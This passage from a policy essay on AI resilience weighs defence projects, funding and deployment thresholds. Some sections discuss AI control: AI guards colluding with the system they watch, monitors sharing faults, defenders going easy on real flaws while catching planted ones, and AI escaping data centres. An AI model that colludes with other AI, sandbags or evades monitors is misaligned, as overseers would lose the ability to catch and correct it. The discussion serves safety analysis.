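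The choice depends on how confident someone is in either forecast. Suppose a quick project takes one year and cuts the risk of catastrophe by 10%, while a slow one costs the same, takes five years and cuts the risk by 30%. Each helps only if dangerous AI arrives after the project is finished. (All these figures are invented.)

| Forecast | Chance that dangerous AI takes more than one year | Chance that it takes more than five years | Average benefit of quick project | Average benefit of slow project |
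|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 70% | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| Long | 99% | 80% | 9.9% | 24% |

Someone who thought both forecasts equally likely would choose the slow project, which would cut the risk by 13.5% on average, compared with about 8.5% for the quick one. Only someone at least 78% confident in the short forecast would prefer the quick project. Slowing down AI also makes slow defences more valuable. If a pause raised the chance of having more than five years from 10% to 40%, the slow project would cut the risk under the short forecast by 12% instead of 3%.

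Some deadlines are close on either view. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), Fist, Khan and colleagues estimated that Chinese and downloadable models trail the leading American ones by about eight months. They concluded that Chinese organisations could probably deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos widely by the end of the year, leaving the United States about four months to prepare. Two of the projects they recommend would take much longer. One is a three-year national effort to find and fix flaws in open-source software, and the other would use AI to rewrite critical code in a safer programming language before 2030.

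### Using AI systems as defenders

AI could make such projects much faster. Bernardi and colleagues suggest using the most advanced models to find and fix flaws before widely available models can exploit them, as Anthropic later did with Project Glasswing. This has some precedent. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that free automated tools have long been able to find software flaws on a scale no person could match. These tools became an important part of defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.

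Many AI defenders working together might restrain a more intelligent system. Carlsmith says it isn't clear how much advantage a superintelligence would have over large numbers of fast, easily copied AI systems only somewhat more intelligent than people.

But Carlsmith also thinks that severely restricting a superintelligent system's options would probably take a great deal of work by AI systems that are roughly as capable. A much weaker AI guard might not understand what the system was doing. Guards capable enough to understand might be dangerous too, and could cooperate with the system they were supposed to restrain. Blocking communication between them would not be enough to prevent this, because they might be able to cooperate without exchanging messages if each correctly anticipated what the others would do.

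AI defenders may also share faults, and Carlsmith thinks this could be true even of successive generations of a model. If five AI monitors each independently missed 20% of attacks, all five would miss the same attack about 0.03% of the time. If there were also a 5% chance that a shared fault made all of them approve an attack, that figure would rise to about 5%, and adding more monitors of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

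An AI defender can also fail by not trying hard enough. A system that checks code carelessly may leave a flaw that another system can use, even if it isn't seeking power itself. People might not notice, because they don't know how many flaws it should have found. They could plant flaws to test it, though a capable system might recognise the planted ones and look harder for those than for real ones.

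AI tools without long-term goals could do some of the defensive work, such as looking for hidden weaknesses in code or judging whether an action is suspicious. Carlsmith adds that some situations may favour defence so strongly that a weaker defender can hold back a stronger attacker.

### A model of cooperative and uncooperative AI

In 2026, the research group EleutherAI built a mathematical model of the AI labour used to build new AI. In this model, cooperative labour tends to produce systems that people can oversee and correct, while uncooperative labour tends to produce systems that resist oversight. Cooperative labour also produces some uncooperative behaviour by accident, and monitoring catches and corrects part of it.

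In the model's central estimate, uncooperative behaviour settles at about 25% of AI labour, which is a share of the work, not the probability of a takeover. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk, but calls that threshold somewhat arbitrary. The share would fall just below 10% if accidents were half as common as assumed, or if detection and correction were three to six times more effective. Both changes are within the model's range of uncertainty.

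In the typical run that goes badly, the uncooperative share passes 20% when AI contributes ten times as much labour as people do, about 1.4 years after the two contributions are equal. The AI Futures Project's estimate would put AI's contribution at Anthropic at about 0.7 times the human contribution. If that estimate is right and the ratio grows as fast as it does in the run, Anthropic would reach ten times in a little over a year and a half.

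The model assumes that all misbehaviour passes itself on to later systems, which is not true today. If most misbehaviour never did so, the uncooperative share would stay small. The model also assumes a constant accident rate and sorts all behaviour into just two groups. EleutherAI describes it as less rigorous than typical academic research and presents it as a proof of concept for part of an early-warning system.

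Such a system could still give false reassurance. In the model, observed misbehaviour usually rises with the true amount, but every good outcome has a bad one that looks almost the same for a while. EleutherAI recommends testing old AI systems with new methods to estimate how much earlier tests missed. Anthropic's published results support the model's prediction that newer tests find more misbehaviour in the same AI system.

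### Who should act?

Resilience depends on many people besides AI developers. The RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) suggests tasks for individuals, companies and infrastructure operators. People could keep some money in an account that no AI agent can use, and companies could limit how many orders an agent may place in an hour. Data centres could develop ways to stop one customer's AI without shutting down the whole building, which would make containment much less disruptive.

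Each company has too little reason to act on its own, because a careless supplier or customer can still pass problems on to it. After the September 11 attacks, researchers worried that companies would underinvest in security for the same reason, and suggested that companies work together.

Jackson argues that resilience can also be a competitive advantage, because a country that adopts AI later but suffers less damage from it might end up ahead. Suppose AI brings the leading country benefits worth 100 a year and does damage worth 95, for a net gain of 5. A rival starts four years later but suffers 5% less damage, so it gains 9.75 a year. Its total gains would overtake the leader's a little over four years after it starts. But if the damage to the leader were only 20 a year, a rival with 5% less damage would need 320 years to catch up. The argument is strong only if AI does nearly as much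 harm as good, or more. According to Jackson, the main American, Chinese and European AI strategies all include measures against AI risks but don't treat managing those risks as a source of national advantage.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, worry in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* about a race in which countries expect that whichever develops artificial general intelligence first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims neither to win the race nor to slow it down. It draws on the Cold War, when a country whose nuclear forces could survive a surprise attack had less reason to fire first. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, similarly proposes resilience,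 mutual restraint and assurance as an alternative to threatening preventive war.

Making the AI industry more resilient could conflict with making society more resilient. Data centres that can withstand a foreign attack may also be harder to shut down if an AI system escapes. A government following the Rideout strategy would therefore need to keep its own secure way of switching them off.

### Who pays?

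Some public programmes to develop defences already exist. Two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, ran a competition to build AI that finds and fixes flaws in critical software. In the 2025 final, the systems found 54 planted flaws and fixed 43 of them. In 2024, the British government announced £8.5 million in grants for research on protecting society from AI risks.

Fist and colleagues want Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. They also recommend $80 million a year for a system to detect new diseases early. Jackson reports that American investment in developing advanced AI has reached hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Together, the two proposals would cost less than a thousandth of that.

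Private funding may be larger but is harder to measure. The OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, has announced plans to invest at least $1 billion over a year, split between AI resilience, medical research, jobs and community programmes. Its longer-term commitment of $25 billion covers AI resilience and curing diseases.

Kapoor and Narayanan think governments neglect resilience partly because it requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, which the American government often handles badly. A president can restrict AI companies much more easily, and restrictions put the burden on the companies that create the risk. But if restrictions are the main defence, a single breakthrough that makes training cheaper could undermine them.

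### Could resilience become an excuse to go faster?

Better defences might encourage developers to take more risks, just as flood barriers can encourage people to build houses on low ground. Suppose a company will accept a 1% chance that its model causes a disaster. If better defences halve that chance, the company might release a model that is twice as dangerous, bringing the risk back to 1%.

Fist and colleagues see some of this extra freedom as a benefit. They say resilience could raise the level of risk at which governments would need to slow AI development. They suggest the American government might not have restricted Claude Fable's deployment if software had been highly secure at the start of 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan also see an advantage in resilience imposing no costs on AI companies. This makes resilience easier to agree on, but also gives companies a reason to promote it instead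 of rules that would restrict them.

The objection is a weak reason to leave society unprotected. Leaving a hospital without backup power would put its patients at risk and probably wouldn't make developers slow down. The objection is a stronger reason not to substitute resilience for safe training. Lifland and colleagues want a pause because they think companies are not on track to align the AI they expect in 2027, and more resilient hospitals and power grids would not make that AI better aligned.

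Governments could reduce the problem by deciding in advance when developers must slow down. Fist and colleagues propose setting risk thresholds for AI that automates AI research. If a system crossed one, companies would have incentives to move people and computing power from the riskiest research into safety, resilience and wider use of existing AI. Governments could refuse to raise a threshold until tests had shown that the new defences worked, so that resilience work did not become an excuse for raising it too early.
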